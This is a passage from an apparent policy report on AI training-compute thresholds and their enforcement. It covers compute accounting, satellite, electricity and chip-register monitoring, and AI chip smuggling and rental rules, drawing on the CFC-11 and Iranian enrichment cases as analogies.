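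Under a hard limit, nobody could lawfully train a new teacher model above the threshold, but any rule that let people keep using models trained before the limit would leave a supply of strong teachers.

### Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and merged models

Developers also use models to write training data more generally, such as textbook exercises or worked solutions. The EU counts the compute used to generate this data if the data stays private. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would have left synthetic data out, because anyone can reuse it to train another model and an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote it. But the Act's preamble explicitly lists synthetic data generation.

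The exemption for public data is reasonable for a developer who only downloads the data. It makes less sense for a company that generated the data itself and then published it. A better definition would count the compute that company used to generate the data, whether or not it published the results.

Both the EU and California definitions already cover reinforcement learning after the main run, but the standard formula measures it poorly. The model writes many attempts at a problem and then learns from some of them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, each token the model learns from requires 26 operations per parameter, more than four times the formula's figure.

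Erben and colleagues describe an extreme case in AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself Go. Choosing each move in its practice games took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took 10^11. Counting only the learning would have missed 99.8% of the compute.

Training after the main run used to matter little for language models. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning added about 1% to Llama 3.1's total. For DeepSeek-R1 the later training was about 20%, and in July 2025 xAI showed that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 used about as much compute as the main run. Chip records include this later training, but chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for memory, so an inspector who assumed normal training utilization would overestimate the total.

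Later training can also push a model over a threshold months after release. The MIRI draft treaty would allow a model trained with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but its developer would have only 5 × 10^22 FLOP left for all further training. Inspectors would have to track the model for as long as anyone kept training it.

Merging combines the weights of several existing models into one. A definition can easily cover this by adding up the compute used to train each model, counting any shared ancestor once, and the EU broadly does so. The sum usually overstates what the merged model can do. If ten models of 10^25 FLOP each were joined into one larger model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component's total, 10^25, instead of 10^26. They concede that developers could exploit this to hide compute. That risk is acceptable for a reporting rule, but a ban should use the sum, because otherwise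 a developer could assemble a forbidden model from permitted parts.

### Longer computation at the time of use

A trained model can often do better, with no additional training compute, if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. DeepSeek tested this on R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1. R1-Zero solved 71% of the AIME problems when it answered each one once, and 87% when it answered each one 64 times and gave its most common answer.

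The extra computation is tiny compared with the thresholds in these laws. A model like R1 could make a thousand attempts at a hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, using about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could run that in four hours, and it is about 1/540,000 of the compute used to train the model.

No definition of training compute can include the computation used when a model runs, because that happens after training and the user decides how much to use. None of the regimes that Ansari (2026) reviews in *Beyond Training* attaches any duty to it. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough computation at the time of use. This hundredfold figure is an illustration with no measurement to support it, but even a much smaller reduction would matter near a threshold. Regulators could require developers to test each model with ample computation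 before release, to find out what a determined user could get out of it. Such a rule would limit capability, and compute would be only one of the test conditions.

If a developer trains a new model on the results of this extra reasoning, the EU does count the compute used to produce them, because they are private synthetic data.

### Is compute still a good first filter?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best-known case for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can in principle verify it. No rival measure has all these advantages; a capability test, for example, needs a finished model. But they defend compute only as a reason to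 look more closely at a model, and a hard threshold requires much more of the metric.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that training-compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker objects that they ignore improvements made when a model is used and assume a stable link between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support.

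Models from 2024 and early 2025 provide some striking evidence for her view. The scores below come from the developers' reports and are based on one answer per problem. The compute totals include the base model.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Unpublished, probably above 10^26 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 80% |
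| Alibaba's 32B model, distilled from R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 39% |

R1 was trained with less compute than the EU's threshold, yet it did as well on this test as o1, then OpenAI's strongest released model. Llama 3.1 was well above the threshold and did badly. R1 used about a fifth more compute than V3 and scored twice as high.

A mathematics contest is a narrow test that favors models trained to reason at length. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 63% correctly and R1 30%. This fits Erben and colleagues' report that compute predicts average performance over many tasks to some degree but is unreliable for any single task. But the dangers lawmakers worry about most, such as help with a biological weapon, may depend on a few particular skills.

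Outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison for 2026, because leading developers seldom publish the training compute of their newest models. Many models now clearly exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, and Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would make the regulator's work manageable, but R1 used only a twenty-fifth of that much compute.

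Hooker is right that a fixed number will miss some strong models, and the distilled ones are the most worrying because they are so cheap to make. Heim and Koessler can reply that a filter needs to find only most of the models worth examining, and that the companies with the strongest models are still among the largest users of compute. Mistakes in a filter are tolerable because an unnecessary notification means some paperwork for the developer, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

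Under a hard limit, the same mistake would block a harmless model or leave a dangerous one legal. The limit's drafters would therefore want a similar power to restrict models below it. Officials would have to justify each use with evidence of what the model can do, and they would often have that evidence only after training.

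## Detecting undeclared activity: CFC-11, secret enrichment plants and hidden data centers

Developers' reports and cloud companies' records help a regulator only with declared training runs. Anyone secretly exceeding a limit will not declare the run, so governments also need ways to detect undeclared activity. In 2018, atmospheric scientists detected illegal production of CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas. Exiles and intelligence agencies twice found secret enrichment plants in Iran.

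### An unexpected slowdown

Factories once used CFC-11 to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Countries had to stop making it by 2010, and their reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million metric tons, which would leak out over decades. Scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster as that store ran down.

The decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 held steady from 2002 to 2012 and then slowed by about half. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tons, give or take 5,000.

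Scientists can estimate annual CFC-11 emissions by adding the amount destroyed each year to the change in the atmospheric total. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere is about 24,000 tons. From 2002 to 2012 the average was roughly 248 parts per trillion, or 6 million tons. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about one part in 57.5 of the gas each year, or 104,000 tons. But the total fell by only 2.1 parts per trillion a year, or 51,000 tons, so new emissions must have replaced the other 53,000. Montzka and colleagues used a model that also tracks how air mixes, and got 54,000 tons a year for that decade and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016.

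The rate of destruction is the weak point in the emissions estimate. If winds carry less CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it, the gas lasts longer, which looks the same as new emissions. Detailed simulations suggested that such changes in the winds could account for up to half of the estimated rise in emissions.

They could not account for all of it. The gap in CFC-11 levels between the Northern Hemisphere, where most industry is, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50%, and the simulations reproduced this only when emissions increased. Air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. In autumns after 2012, samples with more CFC-11 also tended to contain more of the industrial gases that the region emits in large amounts.

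Old foam was an unlikely explanation, because its leak rate would have had to double in fifteen years. Demolition should also have released the gas first in rich countries, where builders had used most of the early foam, but American emissions had been falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

### From the atmosphere to the factories

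Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that the gas was going to Chinese foam producers. It had contacted 25 companies that made foam or its ingredients, according to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*. Eighteen of them, in ten Chinese provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11. Traders said most of the industry used it because it was cheaper and made better foam, according to the agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*.

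The Environmental Investigation Agency's full report, *Blowing It*, calculated that use on this scale could explain most of the extra emissions. The calculation extrapolated from what a few companies said about their industry, but laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies the group had investigated.

Chinese inspectors found much less. Of the 19 foam companies they checked, they cleared 12, detected CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six, according to an embassy letter quoted in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. They also uncovered two illegal producers. The production that official inspections found in 2018 and 2019 was small compared with the rise in emissions.

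Better evidence of the location came from monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to China to detect individual plumes of pollution. When a station records a spike in CFC-11, researchers use weather data to work out where that air has been. They then look for the map of emissions that best explains all the spikes. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* is the researchers' own account.

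*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced an extra 7,000 tons of CFC-11 a year, give or take 3,000, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was about half of the global rise, and no one has located the rest. Matt Rigby explained the difficulty to Eos: "The further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes."

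By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tons, and emissions from eastern China were below their level before the rise. Exposure probably explains only part of the decline. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had dropped a year or two earlier, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. The new foam also remains, and may hold 90,000 to 725,000 tons of CFC-11, most of which will eventually escape.

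Atmospheric measurements revealed a large CFC-11 violation about five years after it began and traced half of it to a region, but they never identified a factory.

### Where stations are missing

An atmospheric monitoring station works best within about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers of the source, according to Ozone Secretariat slides. Large parts of the world have none that close. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) proposes ten new locations, giving priority to southern and south-eastern Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East, and Brazil or Argentina. Each new site would start with air samples collected in flasks twice a week for about six months, to test whether it is suitable before expensive instruments are installed.

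By mid-2026 Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in hosting stations, and the treaty's fund had agreed to support pilot projects. In November, however, the member countries failed to agree on the arrangements for hosts and, according to the Ozone Secretariat, made no decision. The Gosan and Hateruma stations were useful partly because they could operate without China's permission.

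### How Natanz and Fordow became known

A centrifuge plant emits almost nothing that a distant monitoring station could detect. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which the group called a fuel factory. That December the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images and identified the site as a probable centrifuge plant. When IAEA officials visited in February 2003, they saw about 160 assembled centrifuges and underground halls meant to hold about 50,000.

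Building the plant in secret was not clearly illegal. Under the rules Iran then followed, it had to describe a new plant to the IAEA only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The agency had offered countries a stricter rule that required notice as soon as they decided to build, but Iran accepted it only after Natanz became public. In 2007 Iran said it was returning to the old rule, but the IAEA said Iran could not make that change alone.

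By then Iran was working on a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence agencies had been following the site. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. If they were all Iran's oldest model, they would produce some 2,600 SWU a year, less than 2% of what one large power reactor needs. But starting with uranium already enriched to 3.67%, they could produce enough material for a first bomb in about nine months.

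Electricity records would not have revealed the enrichment at Fordow. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, and even at five times that rate the enrichment there would draw only 75 kilowatts, about as much as fifty H100s with their cooling.

### Dust and declarations

Once inspectors get into a building, uranium is very hard to hide. Since 1996 the IAEA has collected environmental samples by wiping surfaces with small cotton cloths. Laboratories search the cloths for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across and measure the isotopes in each one. A particle keeps the enrichment level of the gas it came from, so one cloth can show several of the levels a plant has produced over the years.

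For months in 2003, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated it in the meantime. The inspectors' swipe cloths still picked up enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. In January 2023, samples from the Fordow enrichment plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, above the 60% Iran had declared. Iran attributed them to brief fluctuations in the enrichment process.

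The particles can also mislead, because a sample shows that uranium was present but not how it got there. Some of those from 2003 were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran had made material close to weapons grade. The IAEA later found that most had probably arrived on used centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

Samples help only if inspectors know where to go and can get in. Ordinary safeguards concentrate on nuclear material that a country has declared, which allowed Iraq to keep a large secret program going until 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries now apply. These countries must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge factories, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and trade in specialized equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are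 already at the site.

These declarations are valuable largely because inspectors can compare them. A country that makes parts for 6,000 centrifuges and shows inspectors 5,000 has to explain the difference. The JCPOA went further by letting the IAEA monitor Iran's production of key centrifuge parts for twenty years and its uranium ore concentrate for twenty-five. Iran would have needed a second, secret supply of both to hide a plant. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and the IAEA has lost much of its remaining access since 2025.

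### What could do the atmosphere's job for AI

Computation leaves no gas or dust for inspectors to sample. A data center draws electricity and gives off heat only while it is running, and neither shows what it was computing. Its logs contain more information, but the owner can delete them.

Delays in access are therefore much more serious for AI. The JCPOA let Iran dispute access to an undeclared site for up to 24 days, and the deal's defenders argued that uranium traces would still be there afterward. In 24 days, 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the operator can move the finished model elsewhere.

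What outsiders can notice depends mostly on size. The chip numbers below show how many chips are needed to finish a run in 90 days at half of peak performance. The last row instead shows what the 16 chips allowed by the MIRI draft treaty could do in that time. The last column is a rough judgment.

| H100s | Run completed in 90 days | Power needed | Similar electricity use | What could reveal the site |
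|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 36 megawatts | 30,000 American homes | Satellite images, electricity records, chip records, staff |
| 2,600 | 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 megawatts | A medium-sized factory | Electricity records, chip records, staff |
| 260 | 10^24 FLOP | 0.36 megawatts | A large supermarket | Chip records, staff |
| 16 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.02 megawatts | Fewer than 20 homes | Chip records, perhaps staff |

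Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. The research group Epoch AI already uses photographs of cooling equipment, along with permits and company statements, to estimate the capacity of big American data centers. Such sites take a year or more to build, so governments can start asking questions before the first training run. Ansari notes that infrared images can show waste heat from an undeclared site, but many factories also give off heat.

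Electricity records cover smaller sites if the power company shares them, and governments could use them today for a rough search. The search would produce a list of large power users, which someone would then have to check. Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method would misclassify other computing, such as climate modeling, as AI training.

### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

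In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because they expect covert sites to be difficult to detect and think developers will increasingly be able to link many data centers into one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, passes through a few companies. They would establish where all the chips are at one moment, using company reports, inspections and factory records, and then keep them under observation. Scher later led the work on the MIRI treaty draft.

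Such a record is the closest AI equivalent to atmospheric monitoring, but it has to be very accurate. If governments had to account for ten million H100-equivalents, an error of 1% would leave 100,000 unexplained, enough for a very large secret training run. Chips that left the factory before tracking began are the hardest to account for, because their owners may have resold them or thrown them away without keeping records.

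Inspections can test these records with existing technology. Inspectors would visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could check a random sample rather than every chip. If 1% of a site's declared chips are missing, looking for 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site declared 10,000 chips or a million. Remote checks of a chip's location could eventually replace some visits.

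All this requires governments to let inspectors in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that countries may refuse to sign an agreement if they cannot check whether others comply.

People who work on a secret project can reveal it whatever its size, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. The record supports them, since an opposition group exposed Natanz, and employees and traders told investigators which foam companies used CFC-11. Mauricio Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, three of which rely on people. A data center with 26,000 chips needs builders, electricians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk, while a room with sixteen chips might need only two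 people. In a country that punishes informers severely, even a large project may stay secret for years.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors who find a data center learn only where the chips are. They still have to rule out a forbidden training run there, because most lawful sites could also be used for one.

One method is to account for how a site's chips were used, which gets much harder as the threshold falls, even if the site hides nothing. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million, so the site cannot finish one in a month. A run of 10^25 takes 5.6 million, and inspectors could rule it out by confirming that just over a fifth of the month's chip-hours went to other work. A run of 10^24, the ban threshold in the MIRI draft, takes only 560,000, so inspectors would have to confirm more than 92%.

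Inspectors could confirm the work by repeating a sample of it and comparing the results. This would expose companies' code and data, so Scher and Thiergart say inspectors would have to do it in a data center that both sides trust. They call this "a tall order", and nobody has built such a data center for this purpose.

Automatic classifiers reveal less about a company's work. They infer the type of job from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari cites tests in which they identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, and judges them ready for use at cloud companies that cooperate. No one has systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work.

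Even in cooperative conditions, 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 jobs in a data center are training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of job. It will flag about 59 jobs, of which roughly 50 are not training runs. That many false alarms would be tolerable if a flag only led to a question, but a regulator could not shut down a job on that evidence alone.

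Limiting network connections might be more reliable than trying to recognize large training runs, because it makes those runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still answer users, since text takes up little space. At 14,000 tokens a second for each H100, all 128 chips would send out about 7 megabytes a second. Training across several groups requires exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of 16-bit updates is 140 gigabytes, which would take more than five hours to send at that speed. Newer training methods exchange less data, so regulators would have to keep testing whether the limit was tight enough.

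A group of 128 H100s would need about fifty years to reach 10^26 FLOP, six months to reach 10^24, and less than two days to reach 10^22, so the method suits a high threshold much better than a low one. Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to check that nobody has altered the cables.

Meters inside the chips would take longer to deploy. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against an owner who wants to deceive. More secure designs would put a separate processor in a sealed case that shows signs of tampering, or destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart believe engineers could develop one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. For mechanisms built into new chips, Ansari cites a slower estimate of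 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread adoption. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

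## Stopping diversion: smuggled chips, smuggled refrigerants and rented computing

A register of AI chips helps inspectors only while the chips stay with their registered owners. Since the United States restricted sales to China in 2022, smugglers have bought large numbers of chips through companies in permitted countries and sent them to China. This is diversion, the movement of controlled goods from a permitted buyer or use to a forbidden one. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026.

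### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the upper end of the interval, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips.

Epoch AI tried counting smuggled chips both when they left the lawful supply chain and when they were sold in China. The two totals should be about the same, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

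At the supply end, its researchers listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. They made deductions for false claims and for shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled up the rest, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Their median estimate was the equivalent of 530,000 H100s. A quarter of that is about 130,000, so they in effect counted a little under half of the alleged total and multiplied it by four.

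If the count of 130,000 detected chips is right, the total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.3 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI treats that range of rates as plausible, though one of its footnotes gives 60% as the upper limit. Its central estimate of the rate draws on research that puts detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The comparison is reasonable, because an investigator who catches a smuggler can usually trace earlier shipments too, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

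Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the list of allegations. One is the prosecution of people linked to the server maker Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, or there may be a more ordinary explanation, and the model includes the possibility that none of them went there.

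Smuggled chips can be counted at the selling end because selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise. Reporters found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 that year, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. If 75 dealers handled 1,600 chips each, values near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, they would have sold 120,000. Epoch AI also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass such dealers, which raises the figure to 146,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Averaging the simulations from both methods produced the 660,000 figure.

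*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. The two figures are close partly because Epoch AI's model uses CNAS's assumptions about dealers, so they aren't independent. Most of Epoch AI's total comes from 2025, when smugglers moved an estimated 280,000 chips, about half of them newer models that each count for more than one H100.

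Customs records are a better check because traders file them for other reasons. In September 2026, Juniewicz reported in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and some of these servers probably come from cases already on the list. But a gap this large, in the direction smuggling would produce, makes a total in the low tens of thousands very hard to believe.

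### What prosecutors have found

The US cases differ in size by a factor of several hundred, and they are at different stages.

| Case | What prosecutors say reached China | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Supermicro, California | Servers worth at least $510 million, out of $2.5 billion sold to a front company | Prosecutors charged several people linked to the company in March 2026, but not the company itself |
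| Greg Lui, California | Servers worth more than $300 million | Arrest and indictment in October 2026 |

The Hao Global figure is the firmest because it is backed by a guilty plea, while the others come from charges. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) alleges that Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, sold the equipment to the Chinese government.

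*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes the same route in four federal cases since 2025. A company with no obvious link to China orders the servers and names itself, or a customer in a permitted country, as the final user. The servers go to a third country, often in Southeast Asia, where someone changes the paperwork and ships them on. Prosecutors say one of the companies involved, Janford Realtor, never sold any real estate. In the Hao Global case, workers relabelled Nvidia's chips with an invented brand. Smugglers interviewed by reporters had described their shipments as tea or toys.

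Site visits have not always helped. One order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still lists all 2,400 as diverted. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replicas for inspectors to count in place of real servers that had already left. Inspectors checking chips against a register would therefore have to switch some of the chips on to confirm that they work.

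The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, had a budget of $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three of the cases reported in the press. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for the following year. Even that would be small compared with the smuggling trade, which was worth over $11 billion by the end of 2025 at the prices in the Supermicro case.

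Malaysia has started to help stop diversion. Since 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips or carry them through the country. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million that had been declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they seized 30 more, worth $12.2 million. Officials linked both shipments to one syndicate that had made five smuggling attempts, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

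### Renting the chips instead

Instead of smuggling H100s, a Chinese company could lawfully rent them from a data center in a country such as Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and download the trained model.

This worked because of how the bureau defined an export. It concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power to a foreign customer was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending hardware, software or technical information, and a customer who used a distant computer received none of these. The opinion was sensible when cloud computing mostly meant storage and office software, but it remained in place for four years after the government began restricting the same chips as physical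 goods.

In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this requirement to 2023. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy the chips but could rent them from a Malaysian company without one.

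The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of this gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP, summed across all the chips involved, to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers count as one and that a later change of use can also require a license. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or risk losing future supplies.

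The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. The commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these five countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 of them. At half of peak performance, that many chips would take a month to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than eight years to reach 10^26. A Chinese developer could still stay below the limit and repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, on rented chips in about four months. The limit therefore fits a policy aimed at the largest models, but it would not enforce the 10^24 FLOP ban in the MIRI draft treaty.

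A developer might also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated companies. The definition of linked data centers covers sites that share work over a network, as a single training run across several sites would require. But if the customer's own software connects the sites, each owner may see only one small customer. Front companies can rent chips as easily as they can buy them, so data center companies have to find out who really owns their customers.

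Renting has one advantage for an enforcer, which is that the cloud provider can record what its chips do and cut off a customer. Neither is possible with a smuggled chip. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, argued that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them. A strict rental limit could also push some customers back to smuggled chips.

The rule has economic costs for the countries that host the data centers. In *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, Teoh (2026) cites bankers who say about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia have stalled. *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (The Star, 2026) describes projects that depend on Chinese demand as particularly exposed.

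### Proving where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round trip. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds to reply.

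A smuggler cannot make a chip's reply arrive sooner, so tampering with the connection can only make the chip look farther away. To pass the location check, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key or leave the chip where it was supposed to be. Most smugglers would not answer the check at all. The government would then know the missing chip's serial number and buyer long before a prosecutor could have worked them out from invoices.

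CNAS recommends that chip designers add location checks as software and that the bureau make regular proof of location a condition of export licenses. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could show a chip's location. Because customers can choose whether to install it, it will mostly reassure the government about honest ones. Requiring the check has a commercial cost, since the Chinese authorities had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features and "backdoors" in the H20.

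Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on export-controlled chips, and sellers would have to report any chip they learned was in the wrong place. It had not become law by early December 2026.

Location checks would not stop renting, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. They would also not work on most of the chips already in China, because the owners have no reason to install new software.

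### Smuggled refrigerants

The United States had a similar problem with CFCs. When American companies had to stop making them at the end of 1995, tens of millions of cars still had air conditioners that used CFC-12, and converting one could cost several hundred dollars. Developing countries could still produce the gas lawfully, and Russia was producing it too.

Even before the ban, taxes had made CFC-12 more expensive in the United States than abroad. By 1995 the federal tax was $5.35 a pound, or about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder, more than the gas itself cost abroad. After the ban, a cylinder that cost perhaps $50 to $100 in Mexico sold for several hundred dollars in the United States. Estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s run to around 10,000 metric tons a year. In Miami, customs officials ranked CFCs second to illegal drugs among smuggled goods by value.

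Many smugglers claimed their CFCs were recycled, because the Montreal Protocol did not count trade in used CFCs toward a country's limit and recycled CFC-12 is chemically the same as new CFC-12. Others declared that a shipment was passing through Miami to Latin America and then sold it in Florida.

The American government set up a task force, brought dozens of prosecutions, and required importers of used CFCs to document where each shipment came from. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to license all imports and exports. These measures helped, but the trade also lost its market as old cars were scrapped, and Russia closed its CFC factories in 2000 with foreign funding.

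Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs, do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and the European Union has capped their sales since 2015. In 2018 it cut the cap by about a third in a single step, and prices of common refrigerants rose to roughly six to ten times their 2014 level. The same gases stayed cheap in Turkey and Ukraine.

In its 2019 report *Doors Wide Open*, the Environmental Investigation Agency compared customs data with the EU's register of quota holders. It estimated that importers had brought in HFCs equivalent to 16.3 million tons of carbon dioxide outside the quota system in 2018, about 16% of the legal quota. If all of it had been HFC-134a, the gas in most car air conditioners, it would have weighed about 11,400 tons. In 2021 the agency estimated that the illegal trade was 20 to 30% of the size of the legal trade, with Romania as a main entry point.

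### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment program using centrifuge designs he had taken from the Netherlands, began selling the technology abroad in the late 1980s. His customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of an advanced design. At about 5 separative work units (SWU) a year each, they could have enriched enough uranium for about nine bombs a year.

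Khan's partners spread the work over several countries so that no supplier saw the whole machine. One supplier, a Malaysian engineering company, made thousands of aluminum parts and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no law against exporting the parts, and they went to Dubai, where front companies arranged the next shipment.

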